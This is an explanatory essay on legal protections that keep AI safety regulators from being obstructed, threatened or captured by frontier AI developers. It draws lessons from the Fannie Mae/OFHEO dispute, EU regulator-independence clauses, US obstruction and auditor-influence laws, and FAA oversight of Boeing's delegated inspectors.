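# Legal protections for AI safety regulators against pressure from the firms they regulate

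## What a regulator must be protected from

A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce safety duties on firms. The firms often have more money and lawyers than the regulator, and engineers who know the product better than any official does. In fields such as aviation, banking and nuclear power, lawmakers have therefore made it harder for a company to obstruct, threaten, reward or mislead the people who oversee it, or to deprive them of funding. Governments now face the same problem with frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

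Fannie Mae, the American mortgage-finance company, is an unusually well-documented case of such pressure. Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) in 1992 to supervise Fannie Mae and its sister company Freddie Mac. In 2003 OFHEO opened a special examination of Fannie Mae. The next spring the company's lobbyists prompted a congressional request that the housing department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, investigate how OFHEO was running the examination. OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006) describes a draft on the company's computers that nearly matched the letter Congress sent, and Fannie Mae's head of government relations admitted under oath that the request came from the company. Around September 2004 the lobbyists also tried to add a provision to a spending bill withholding $10 million from OFHEO until it had a new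 director.

The pressure mostly failed. Congress replaced the $10 million clause with a non-binding call for the director and his deputy to leave. In December 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose help Fannie Mae had sought against OFHEO, sided with OFHEO on the accounting and ordered the company to restate its results. OFHEO was a party to the dispute, so its interpretation of the company's motives deserves some caution, but the draft letter, the emails and the sworn testimony are harder to dismiss.

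### Independence from government and independence from firms

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compares regulators to referees. Its *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) says regulators should act objectively and consistently, without conflict of interest, bias or undue influence. A regulator is independent of government if no minister, president or legislator can dictate the outcome of a particular case or punish an official for it, and independent of regulated firms if no company can do so. Even with both kinds of independence, ministries still make the policy and parliaments still approve it.

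Regulators often need independence from government to be independent of firms, because a company can seldom sack an official or cut an agency's budget itself, but it can ask politicians to do so. Fannie Mae did not control OFHEO's budget, but the 1992 Act made the agency depend on annual appropriations, which OFHEO counted as a political victory for the company. In an OECD survey of regulators, 88% also received their budgets one year at a time, and in most cases the government's executive branch appointed the head. These figures show how many regulators are open to pressure through politicians, not how often anyone applies it.

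The same worry has arisen in AI. The US government tests new models through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In November 2026 the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. La Nación ran the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics feared that the White House might soften CAISSI's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the President could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money.

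However, independence from government is not enough, because an agency that ministers cannot control may still depend on the industry for data and recruits. Protected agencies should also remain open to audit. An earlier Inspector General inquiry into OFHEO cleared its pay levels but found that it sometimes paid too much for staff lodging, which is a proper matter for an inspector to examine. The 2004 request was a problem because the firm under examination had procured it.

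### How capture works

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of the firms it oversees instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the classic statement of the idea in 1971, concluding that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The reasoning is that a few firms with a great deal at stake organise easily, while each member of the public has too little at stake to bother. Some writers apply the term to any special interest that sways state action. This section uses the narrower sense, in which firms come to control their own regulator.

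Dickinson (2026), quoting Stigler, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that statutes written for AI will end up favouring the largest technology companies, so courts should apply the general law of fraud, contract and injury instead. The argument is stronger against detailed rules that only a large company can afford to follow. It is weaker against clauses that protect officials from threats, because these give an incumbent no commercial advantage. A court hearing an injury claim against an AI developer also needs facts that the developer holds.

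Capture can come about through bribery, through dependence on the firm's information, or through a shared outlook, and the remedies differ. Criminal law can punish both sides of a bribe. An honest official who depends on the firm's information may still reach the firm's conclusion, because the firm chose what to show. A right of access helps, along with staff who can interpret what they find. Officials who spend their careers among a firm's engineers may come to find the firm's assumptions obvious without any payment or secrecy, and prosecution cannot remedy that. Fannie Mae promoted such an outlook by presenting its goals as identical to national housing policy. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) records the criticism that the new government institutes' relations with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

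Firms have several channels through which to press an overseer, and Fannie Mae used or considered most of them:

- Obstruction. In November 2003 a manager, Roger Barnes, left the company and handed back documents that supported his allegations of improper accounting. Fannie Mae's lawyers waited until February 2004 to share them with OFHEO.
- Threats. The company alleged that OFHEO employees were acting improperly, perhaps even criminally, when they released information about it.
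- Rewards. OFHEO's published findings centre on hostility rather than favours, but a well-paid job after public service is a reward that nobody needs to promise aloud. Over half the regulators in the OECD survey placed no restrictions on where their professional staff worked before or afterwards.
- Control of money. A company memorandum of January 2000 listed, among the favours to seek in Congress, "keeping OFHEO in the appropriations process".
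- Control of information. Senior management's goal, in OFHEO's judgement, was to make the agency rely so heavily on the company's data and expertise that Fannie Mae would in effect regulate itself.
- Appeals to politicians and other officials. In January 2003 the chief operating officer, Daniel Mudd, wrote that a Treasury official had agreed to talk to the SEC about what to do if OFHEO "was not falling in line".
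- Lawsuits. In April 2004 a company lawyer proposed suing OFHEO because it was seeking action from Congress.

OFHEO condemned the interference with its examination as "unsafe and unsound", a standard from banking supervision that applies to much conduct that isn't criminal. A law for AI developers would need its own test, which would be harder to draft because it would have to cover threats and the withholding of documents while leaving firms free to lobby and sue.

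### Four kinds of protected person

A legal clause that protects the agency from pressure may not protect its staff, and vice versa. The agency needs secure funding, adequate powers and a legal existence that a change of minister cannot end. Its staff, from the director to junior examiners, need protection for their jobs and reputations, and against personal legal threats.

The law also relies on the judgement of assessors, meaning people or organisations outside the regulator that examine a firm's safety for legal purposes, whoever pays for the work. Some AI proposals would have government license private assessors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to judge whether a developer adequately controls catastrophic risk. Financial auditors already hold a similar position, and Fannie Mae's records illustrate its weakness. Fannie Mae paid the fees of its outside auditor, KPMG.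 In 1998 two finance managers advised the company's president not to discuss a planned accounting change with KPMG until the year had ended, in case KPMG told them to book it at once.

The last protected person works for the firm but performs a regulatory function, such as an engineer on a manufacturer's payroll who certifies its products on the government's behalf. At Fannie Mae, the closest equivalent was the head of internal audit. OFHEO objected that he answered to the chief financial officer and took part in the company's pay programmes. Apparently without anyone needing to threaten him, he told his auditors to have the earnings target "branded in your brains" and, in 2003, certified that the company's accounting policies met the required standards. He later told OFHEO that he had not evaluated whether the financial statements met those standards.

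Whistleblower law protects people who report wrongdoing, as Barnes did. An employee with a regulatory function needs protection during routine work, when a manager may be pressing for a signature by a deadline but there is no wrongdoing to report.

### Who oversees frontier AI in late 2026

The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal basis of the main bodies that examine frontier models. It is part of the European Commission and has regulatory powers under the EU's AI Act. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues contrasted it with the British, American and Japanese institutes, which were technical bodies with no regulatory powers.

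The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In 2024 the government was drafting a bill to make it an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. Parliament has not yet passed such a law.

CAISSI is weaker still. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, noted that the centre called itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. In April 2026 its director lost the post within days of starting. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in October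 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself secure the director's job. The President's power over such posts is the subject of the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*.

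Industry lobbying does not always weaken an overseer. OpenAI, one of the developers whose models the centre tests, asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. But a body that relies on the firms it tests to lobby for its budget is in an awkward position.

American states have enforcement powers that CAISSI lacks. California's Attorney General, for example, can seek civil penalties under the state's frontier AI law. How much power the states keep depends partly on Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act was reworking it to override only state laws less strict than the Act.

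### Should the British institute become a regulator?

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the institute to become an independent regulator with power to license and to forbid. The group's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes one licence for training any model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), another for large data centres and a third for applications built on licensed models. A board could order a model to be shut down. The argument for such a regulator is that companies' safety commitments are still voluntary, so a developer can break one without breaking the law.

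The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, also wanted a statute and limited political control, but for a body with no regulatory role. Its *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argued that the AI institute was valuable for its technical standing and its collaborative relationship with industry, and that enforcement would undermine both. It offered as a model the National Data Guardian, an adviser with statutory independence but without the enforcement powers held by a separate regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. The paper accepted that frontier AI might eventually need a new regulator, but judged that current systems posed limited security risks and did not yet justify restrictive rules.

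That judgement about timing looks much weaker now. By May 2026, as Hatheway noted, the developer Anthropic had withheld a model called Mythos because of cybersecurity risks. The point about trust remains more convincing, since engineers may well speak more freely to a scientist than to someone who can fine their employer. But relying on this trust also gives the firm power over the institute. If a developer can end access whenever it likes, the institute always has a reason not to publish findings the developer would strongly dislike. The Guardian model addresses the worry about candour by dividing the work between a technical body and an enforcer, but firms could still end the technical body's access unless the law obliges them to admit it too.

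### What changes when the firm is private

Shareholders owned Fannie Mae, but Congress had chartered it, and a statute let its regulator, OFHEO, examine its books, set its capital standards and review its executives' pay. A frontier AI developer has no such charter. A minister can instruct a government laboratory to hand over its test results, but a private company can refuse unless a statute, a court order or a contract obliges it to.

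Private firms also have rights that a public body generally lacks. They may criticise their regulator in public and lobby to change its powers, and in the United States the constitution protects much of that speech. A clause against interference must therefore prohibit coercion and deceit but allow persuasion. Firms also have property rights, and a developer can claim its model weights (the numbers that training produces) and internal test results as trade secrets. Fannie Mae made a similar claim when it objected that outside consultants hired by OFHEO would see confidential information. Such an objection could cripple a small agency that needs outside expertise. Hatheway observed that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems already work for the laboratories that build them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

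Freedom-of-information law does not fill the gap, because it lets citizens request papers from public bodies but generally not from private companies. Even when a company has given documents to a regulator, exemptions for commercial secrets may keep them from the public. The evidence against Fannie Mae came to light because OFHEO could demand it. OFHEO's *Fannie Mae Façade* (2006) reports that the examination covered nearly eight million pages of documents. An overseer that works by voluntary agreement could face the same campaign without ever seeing the emails.

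## Clauses that forbid interference with a regulator

Many laws forbid interference with a regulator, but a surprising number of them bind only the regulator itself or the government. A firm can push as hard as it likes without breaking one of those. Each clause has six elements, and checking all six is the quickest way to find out what it would do to a company like Fannie Mae:

- whom the clause binds
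- whose work it protects
- what conduct it forbids
- what state of mind a breach requires, such as intent, recklessness or mere carelessness
- what sanction follows
- who enforces it

One weak element can make the whole clause ineffective. For example, a ban on threatening examiners would not have covered Fannie Mae's request for an Inspector General inquiry, because the company could get the inquiry through Congress without threatening anyone.

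### Duties on the regulator's own staff

Article 52 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the members of each national data protection authority to "remain free from external influence, whether direct or indirect". They may neither seek nor take instructions from anybody, including companies and ministers. But the duty rests on the official, so a technology company does not breach Article 52 by calling a data protection commissioner and demanding that she drop a case, although the commissioner does if she gives way.

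The EU's electricity rules explicitly cover instructions from private firms. Article 57 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/944 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires member states to ensure that the staff and managers of the national energy regulator act independently of any market interest. They must not seek or take direct instructions from "any government or other public or private entity". The EU repeated the rule for gas in 2024, as shown in the University of Liège's (2026) table of independence rules for energy regulators.

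The word "direct" narrows the clause. A utility has hardly given a direct instruction if it only hints that a decision would disappoint it, so a case against an official who acted on the hint would have to rely on the vaguer duty about market interests. The GDPR's wording is wider but, like the directive's, doesn't bind the company.

The sanctions in Article 57 also apply only to the official. A member state may dismiss a board member who no longer meets the article's conditions, which would include one who takes orders from a utility. Elsewhere the directive lets the regulator fine a grid operator or its parent group up to 10% of annual turnover for breaching their obligations, but Article 57 imposes no obligations on these companies.

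When someone does invoke Article 57, it is likely to be against a government. In January 2025, a letter to Slovenia, apparently from the European Commission's energy department, cited the article in response to announced plans to dismiss the remaining members of the energy regulator's council. Forbes Slovenia (2025) published the letter. The EU's courts have also ruled against member states over the independence of their regulators.

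Clauses of this kind don't deter the company, but they are still worth having. They give an honest official a legal reason to refuse, and a state that disciplines an official for obeying a company doesn't have to prove anything about the company's motives.

### Duties on governments: the European Central Bank

Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which protects the European Central Bank (ECB), goes further and binds outsiders. It begins much as the GDPR does: the ECB, the national central banks and their decision-makers may not seek or take instructions from EU institutions, from any member state's government or "from any other body". The EU institutions and the governments also undertake "not to seek to influence the members of the decision-making bodies", so even a failed attempt is a breach.

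The first half of Article 130 bars central bankers from taking instructions from any other body, which presumably includes commercial banks. The second half, which forbids trying to influence central bankers, binds only EU institutions and governments, and the ECB's own account of the rule, *Independence*, describes it the same way. A commercial bank's chief executive can therefore pressure a central bank governor without breaking the treaty, though a finance minister cannot. The article sets no penalty for breaking either rule.

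Adding AI developers to a copy of Article 130 would be a poor solution. A developer bound "not to seek to influence" its regulator could not comment on a draft rule, dispute a test result or tell an examiner that they had misread a graph. Governments can accept such a broad restriction because they have other ways to set policy. Obstruction offences are narrower because they forbid only particular methods of influence.

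### Obstruction offences

An obstruction offence punishes anyone, including a company, who blocks, deceives or threatens an official using legal powers. Section 33 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act* (1974) protects workplace inspectors in this way. In the United States, Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers proceedings before federal agencies in section 1505 and federal audits in section 1516. In 1990 Congress added section 1517 to protect bank examiners (*Obstructing examination of financial institution*, 2023). All four offences apply to anyone, but their other elements differ.

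| Element | Health and Safety at Work Act, section 33 | U.S. Code, section 1505 | U.S. Code, section 1516 | U.S. Code, section 1517 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose work | Inspectors using their powers or doing their duties | Federal agencies with a proceeding pending | Federal auditors and quality inspectors, mainly those who check recipients of over $100,000 a year in federal money | Federal agencies examining a financial institution |
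| Conduct | Obstructing an inspector, stopping others from answering one, making false statements | Influencing, obstructing or impeding, or trying to | Trying to influence, obstruct or impede | Obstructing, or trying to |
| State of mind | Intent for obstruction; knowledge or recklessness for false statements | Acting "corruptly", or using threats or force | Intent to deceive or defraud the United States | Acting "corruptly" |
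| Sanction | Penalties in Schedule 3A of the Act | A fine, up to five years in prison, or both | The same | The same |
| Enforcer | Public prosecutors and, in England and Wales, inspectors themselves | Federal prosecutors | Federal prosecutors | Federal prosecutors |

The British offence is the most practical of the four for an inspector visiting a company. It covers anyone who prevents another person from answering an inspector's questions, so a manager who tells an engineer to keep quiet can commit it without meeting the inspector. A separate paragraph makes it an offence to contravene a requirement imposed by an inspector, and does not include a word such as "intentionally". In England and Wales, authorised inspectors can prosecute in the lower courts themselves under section 39 of the Act, which the Health and Safety Executive lists among their powers (HSE, 2022).

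Section 1505 has a harder test. Under *19.6 Obstruction of Justice*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a proceeding was pending, that the defendant knew of it, and that the defendant intentionally obstructed or influenced it by corrupt or threatening means. Acting "corruptly" can include making misleading statements and withholding documents, according to a definition Congress added in 1996. But the chapter exempts genuine legal representation, which leaves room for a company's lawyers to contest almost every request.

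Section 1517 avoids one of these hurdles by protecting the examination itself, so prosecutors do not have to identify a pending proceeding. This suits banking, where examiners visit healthy banks as well as suspect ones, and would suit routine testing of AI models for the same reason. Section 1516 protects people who work for the government under contract. An AI regulator that hired outside specialists to inspect a developer would want similar protection for them, preferably without the condition about federal money.

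People have gone to prison for the banking offence. In 1999 regulators closed the First National Bank of Keystone, in West Virginia, after examiners found that it had already sold $515 million of the assets on its books. American Banker reported that FBI agents then found bank records in a 100-foot trench at the ranch of Terry Church, a senior executive. Its article *Failed Bank's Files Found Buried; 2 Execs Jailed* describes the arrest of Church and a colleague, Michael Graham, for conspiring to obstruct the examination. Graham was sentenced to more than four years for the obstruction, and later to twelve and a half years for bank fraud and money laundering, according to American Banker's *Up to 13 Years for Keystone Execs*.

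Smaller deceptions can also lead to prison. Martin Smith, a former vice president of an Iowa bank, admitted backdating a loan document, according to *Former Center Point Bank Vice President Pleads Guilty to Aiding and Abetting* (2018), a notice from the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The inspector general's *Former Bank Vice President Who Aided the Obstruction of an FDIC Investigation* (2019) reports that Smith was sentenced to at least a year in prison and ordered to pay more than $1.2 million in restitution.

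Rabobank National Association, the Californian subsidiary of a Dutch bank, pleaded guilty in February 2018 to conspiring with several former executives to impede an examination by its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (Justice Department, 2018). Three executives had tried to obstruct the 2012 examination to avoid the kind of sanctions that had followed similar failures in 2006 and 2008, according to The Asian Banker's *Rabobank agrees to pay $368 million over processing illicit funds*. The bank also gave the regulator false and misleading information in reply to a critical report in 2013. The charge was the general federal offence of conspiracy rather than section 1517 by itself (International Enforcement Law Reporter).

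Rabobank received two years' probation and a $500,000 fine, which the Justice Department described as the statutory maximum. It also forfeited $368,701,259, but that was for the illicit money it had allowed through its accounts. The fine was about 0.14% of the forfeiture. A bank that expected to pay only the fine would have a financial reason to mislead its regulator.

In all three cases the offenders hid or falsified information. None was prosecuted for threatening an examiner's career or trying to cut an agency's budget, the kinds of pressure Fannie Mae put on OFHEO.

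### The American ban on improper influence over auditors

Congress came closer to forbidding pressure itself in section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects the outside accountants who audit companies' financial statements. The SEC implemented the section through Rule 13b2-2, which it explained in *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003). The rule forbids a company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, to "coerce, manipulate, mislead, or fraudulently influence" the auditor.

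The SEC reads "direction" as broader than supervision, so the rule can apply to people other than the company's managers and employees, such as a customer, supplier or lawyer who helps an executive deceive the auditor. It can even apply to a partner in the audit firm who presses a colleague to approve the accounts. An AI developer could also press an assessor through a cloud provider or an investor, and a clause that named only the developer would not cover either of them.

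The protection can begin before the audit, while the company is still choosing an auditor, if an executive offers an audit firm the job on condition that it approve improper accounts. It continues after the engagement ends, when the auditor may have to decide whether to withdraw an old report. It does not cover a company's internal auditors, except where an outside auditor uses their work, so it would have given Fannie Mae's head of internal audit little help. American aviation law has a separate clause for employees in a comparable position.

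The four verbs are abstract, so the SEC gave six examples of conduct that could break the rule:

- offering bribes or other financial incentives, including a future job or a contract for other services
- giving the auditor an inaccurate or misleading legal analysis
- cancelling an engagement, or threatening to, if the auditor objects to the company's accounting
- trying to have a partner taken off the audit for objecting
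- blackmail
- physical threats

A company may replace its auditor or buy consulting services for many good reasons, and the SEC accepted that such decisions alone do not violate the rule. They do violate it when an executive makes them conditional on a favourable audit. Several commenters wanted job offers removed from the SEC's list of conduct that could violate the rule, because the Act already imposed a cooling-off period before certain auditors could take senior posts at a client. The SEC kept them on the list because an offer that complies with the cooling-off period can still tempt an auditor. It also agreed that verbal abuse, unreasonable deadlines and late delivery of documents could violate the rule in some circumstances.

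The biggest dispute was over state of mind. Section 303 forbids improper influence "for the purpose of" making the financial statements materially misleading. The rule instead applies if the person "knew or should have known" that the conduct, if successful, could have that result. Under this negligence standard, a person who never thought about the consequences can breach the rule if a reasonable person would have foreseen them. Several commenters argued that Congress had required fraudulent intent. The SEC answered with the example of an officer who bullies an auditor into skipping a check to hide his own embezzlement. A strict purpose test might let him off because his purpose is to conceal a theft, even though he could easily have foreseen that the accounts would be wrong.

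The SEC also refused to read "fraudulently" as applying to all four verbs, because coercing someone is already a purposeful act. It moved the word to the end of the list to make clear that it applies only to "influence". A failed attempt still counts, which matters to an auditor who resists the pressure and then wants to complain about it.

Breaking the rule can lead to cease-and-desist orders, injunctions, and civil or criminal penalties, according to a client note from the law firm Dorsey (2003). But only the SEC can enforce it in civil cases, so neither investors nor the auditor who received the threat can sue under it. The SEC treated this limit as a reason to accept the lower standard of fault, since it removed the risk that private lawsuits would multiply.

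There appears to be no public count of how often the SEC has enforced the rule since 2003. The release lists earlier actions against people who carelessly gave auditors misleading confirmations. In one, from 2000, Ronald Davies gave a misleading answer when the company Hybrid and its auditors asked about a customer's right to return goods. He had information that should have alerted him to a concealed side agreement. These cases suggest that the SEC could enforce a negligence standard against people who mislead auditors, but they provide little evidence about coercion. Without later figures, there is no good basis for assuming that the rule has prevented much of it.

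### Why pressure often escapes these clauses

Intent is hard to prove. A manager who sends documents late can blame legal review, trade secrets or a heavy workload, and sometimes the excuse will be true. A prosecutor would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt why Fannie Mae's lawyers waited to share Roger Barnes's documents. The negligence standard in the SEC's rule makes this problem easier, but most obstruction offences don't have one.

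Pressure can also be implicit. An examiner may know that a developer hires former officials at several times their government salary and has never hired one who wrote a hostile report. This can influence her even if nobody mentions it. A negligence standard doesn't help, because a ban on interference would still require someone to have taken an action, and having a reputation doesn't count as one. Rules on later employment would address this incentive better.

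Victims of threats may have good reasons to keep quiet. An auditor who reports a threat could lose the client, and an official who reports one could lose the prospect of a job. An agency head may prefer to settle the matter privately rather than quarrel publicly with a company that has allies in the legislature. Keystone's fraud came to light because examiners checked the assets and FBI agents dug up buried documents, but a spoken threat leaves no such evidence.

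Some of the main AI overseers also have few powers that a firm could obstruct. A developer that withdraws from voluntary testing breaks no law, even if it does so to punish the testers for an unwelcome finding. The tests that the US Commerce Department's centre runs might not count as a "pending proceeding" under section 1505. Legislators would have to give that centre and the UK AI Security Institute a right to demand access before an obstruction offence could protect either of them much.

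### Making the clauses easier to enforce

The most direct solution to the problem of intent is to test what a reasonable person would have foreseen, as the SEC's rule does. The main objection is that this test will make people afraid to talk. Commenters warned the SEC that customers, suppliers and lawyers would say less to auditors if a careless statement could break the law. The SEC replied that it had pursued careless statements for years and did not intend to punish honest and reasonable mistakes or "those who actively debate accounting or auditing issues".

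That reply is fairly convincing for accounting, where detailed standards help show when a report is unwarranted. It is less convincing for frontier AI, where competent engineers still disagree about what a test result means. If a developer argues that an assessor has overestimated a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, a court might struggle to tell whether the developer is pressing for a misleading report or correcting a mistake.

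A drafter could reduce the problem by concentrating on procedure. The SEC's rule already covers pressure on an auditor to skip required checks, leave a faulty report in place, or keep matters from the company's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit. An equivalent rule for AI would cover pressure on an assessor to drop a planned test, leave a discredited report in place, or hide a finding from the regulator. A court could recognise most of these without deciding how dangerous the model was. It also seems fair to reserve prison for deliberate interference and punish carelessness with civil fines. Setting those fines as a share of turnover, as the EU does for grid operators, would avoid penalties as trivial as the one Rabobank paid.

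Section 33 of the British Act offers a way to avoid the question of motive by making it an offence to fail to meet an inspector's specific demand. Under a similar rule for AI, the regulator might order a developer to provide a particular version of a model by Friday, with its usual safeguards switched off. The prosecutor would then have to prove only that the developer missed the deadline. This works well for obtaining documents and access but does not address threats or job offers.

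Mandatory logging of contacts would help with pressure applied in conversation. The developer and the regulator would each record who met or called whom, when, and what they asked for, and an outside body could compare the two logs. Close precedents are hard to find, but the nearest is probably Article 59 of the EU electricity directive, which has regulators monitor communications between certain grid operators and the energy groups that own them. That monitoring is meant to check that the operator follows its own obligations, so it doesn't cover calls to the regulator.

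A log of contacts can show that an executive called the regulator the day before a finding was removed, though it cannot prove intent. It would be less useful against a campaign like Fannie Mae's, which ran partly through Congress and the Treasury. Extending the log to contacts with politicians about a regulator would catch more, but it would also raise concerns about the right to lobby. People who want to keep a contact out of the log can usually meet privately.

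Lawmakers could require victims of interference to report it, so that fewer stay silent. Under the SEC's rule, an auditor who discovers a breach must treat it as an illegal act under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which sets out what the auditor has to do next. A nervous auditor can then tell the client that keeping quiet would break the law. Examiners and private assessors of AI models could have the same duty. They would need to report to someone outside their chain of command, because an examiner's director may also want the developer's goodwill. Even then, the person under pressure has to decide whether a remark was a threat or a joke, and someone who hopes to work for the company will be inclined to dismiss it as a joke.

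## Aviation: a law against pressing inspectors employed by the manufacturer

Employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the government's safety inspection in American aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator, authorises engineers employed by Boeing to judge on its behalf whether Boeing's aircraft meet federal rules. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress made it unlawful in December 2020 for supervisors at such companies to interfere with that work (49 U.S.C. § 44742). The engineers' position is much like that of Fannie Mae's head of internal audit, who worked for the firm but whose judgement outsiders relied on.

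### How a manufacturer certifies its own aircraft

An American manufacturer cannot sell an aircraft for use in the United States until the FAA has certified it. The FAA may delegate parts of this job to companies under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which it set up in 2005. The process has five steps:

1. The FAA authorises a company to act for it. The law calls such a company an ODA holder.
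2. The company selects people, mostly its own employees, for an ODA unit. The law calls them unit members.
3. The FAA decides which tasks to give the unit. The programme's aim is for the unit to handle well-understood or low-risk designs while the FAA keeps safety-critical and novel ones.
4. The company produces evidence that the design complies with the rules. A unit member examines the tests and inspections on the FAA's behalf and finds that the design complies or that it doesn't.
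5. The FAA reviews the unit's work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and issues a type certificate, which approves the design. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate before an airline can receive it.

Unit members remain company employees throughout. Boeing pays and supervises them, and they may have ordinary engineering duties alongside their work for the FAA.

The FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers' employees because it has too few experts of its own. Aviation authorities around the world use such employees for their knowledge of particular products, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA has done so for more than 50 years, and has delegated more as aircraft have become more complex. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved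 about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

A review team that the FAA commissioned after the crashes found that the office overseeing Boeing had 45 employees and was responsible for about 1,500 unit members. Only 24 of the employees were engineers, six of them senior. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of these were new engineers with little airworthiness experience. An agency that delegates work because it lacks specialists will also struggle to check that work.

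The 2005 programme made this harder by loosening the FAA's ties to individual inspectors. Previously, the FAA had appointed inspectors, and each had a regular contact at the agency. The new programme let experienced companies such as Boeing appoint and manage their own, and Boeing's inspectors came to deal with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers and advisers. The FAA wanted fewer enquiries to answer. But a former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that inspectors under the old one "knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check had gone.

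### What went wrong at Boeing

The committee's investigation took 18 months and drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Its Democratic staff wrote the final report, in which they blamed both Boeing and the FAA and attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks. The delegated work came to include safety documents for MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single external sensor, and in both 737 MAX crashes false readings from that sensor activated it repeatedly.

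MCAS was the kind of novel feature that the FAA had intended its own engineers to review. Yet in 2013 a Boeing unit member approved a plan to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system rather than a new function. The committee found several other cases in which unit members did not pass important safety information to the FAA because no rule required them to, although they had tried to raise some of these matters inside Boeing. The FAA's review team also said that Boeing's internal procedures made it harder for unit members to talk to the agency directly.

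The best evidence of pressure on the inspectors is a survey that Boeing ran in November 2016 and a whistleblower gave to the committee. More than 520 members of Boeing's unit took part. Of those who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group had encountered it more than once. In addition, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over their dual role.

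If the unit was about as large in 2016 as it was in 2019, only a third of its members answered the survey, and people who had felt pressure may have been more willing to respond. The committee also alternates between pressure that inspectors "experienced" and potential pressure that they "perceived", which are different. Still, 39% of the respondents is about 200 people. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, told the committee that 97% of the employees surveyed understood how to report pressure. This is less reassuring than he seems to have intended, because it means that many inspectors knew how to report pressure but were afraid to do so.

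Pressure also reached the FAA, whose senior managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, as they did over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. When the FAA later surveyed its aviation safety staff, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought that external pressure interfered with safety decisions. One respondent from the safety staff compared dealing with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the safety staff replied to the survey.

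The evidence about MCAS itself suggests that excessive delegation and inspectors' narrow view of what the FAA needed to know mattered more than bullying. A ban on threats would have done little about the first two problems.

The FAA already had some means of acting against bullying before Congress legislated. A regulation required ODA holders to ensure that no interference affected the unit's work. At the end of 2015 the FAA also reached a settlement with Boeing, after finding that employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing the company instead. Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in its ODA programme "will not advocate" for the company. Boeing's survey, which produced the 39% figure, came ten months after the settlement took effect. In August 2020 the FAA (2020) proposed penalties of $1.25 million over allegations that included Boeing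 managers pressing inspectors at a plant in South Carolina. Because all these measures were aimed at the company, the main thing Congress added in December 2020 was a penalty for the manager responsible.

### Section 44742, clause by clause

Subsection (a) requires the FAA to "continuously seek to eliminate or minimize interference" by any ODA holder. It sets no penalty for failing to do so, but the duty means FAA officials cannot easily dismiss a complaint as the company's internal business.

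Subsection (b) prohibits supervisory employees of certain ODA holders from committing "an act of interference" with a unit member's work for the FAA. It applies to holders that manufacture a transport category airplane, the regulatory class that includes airliners. Each violation exposes the individual to a civil penalty under the general penalty provision of aviation law, but not to imprisonment. The subsection sets no separate penalty for the company, but it preserves the FAA's other powers, so the FAA can still fine the company, or suspend or end its authority to certify its own aircraft.

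Subsection (c) requires a unit member at one of these manufacturers to report interference promptly to an office that the company designates. That office must investigate and send the FAA a report of its results, any action the company took and any mitigating factors. An inspector who is reluctant to complain can at least point to the legal duty to report. The drawback is that the official process for complaints about the company starts in one of its own offices.

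Subsection (d) defines interference in two ways. It covers "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment, beratement or threats, if a reasonable person would conclude that it was meant to influence a unit member improperly. It also covers the presence of other duties that conflict with the member's work for the FAA.

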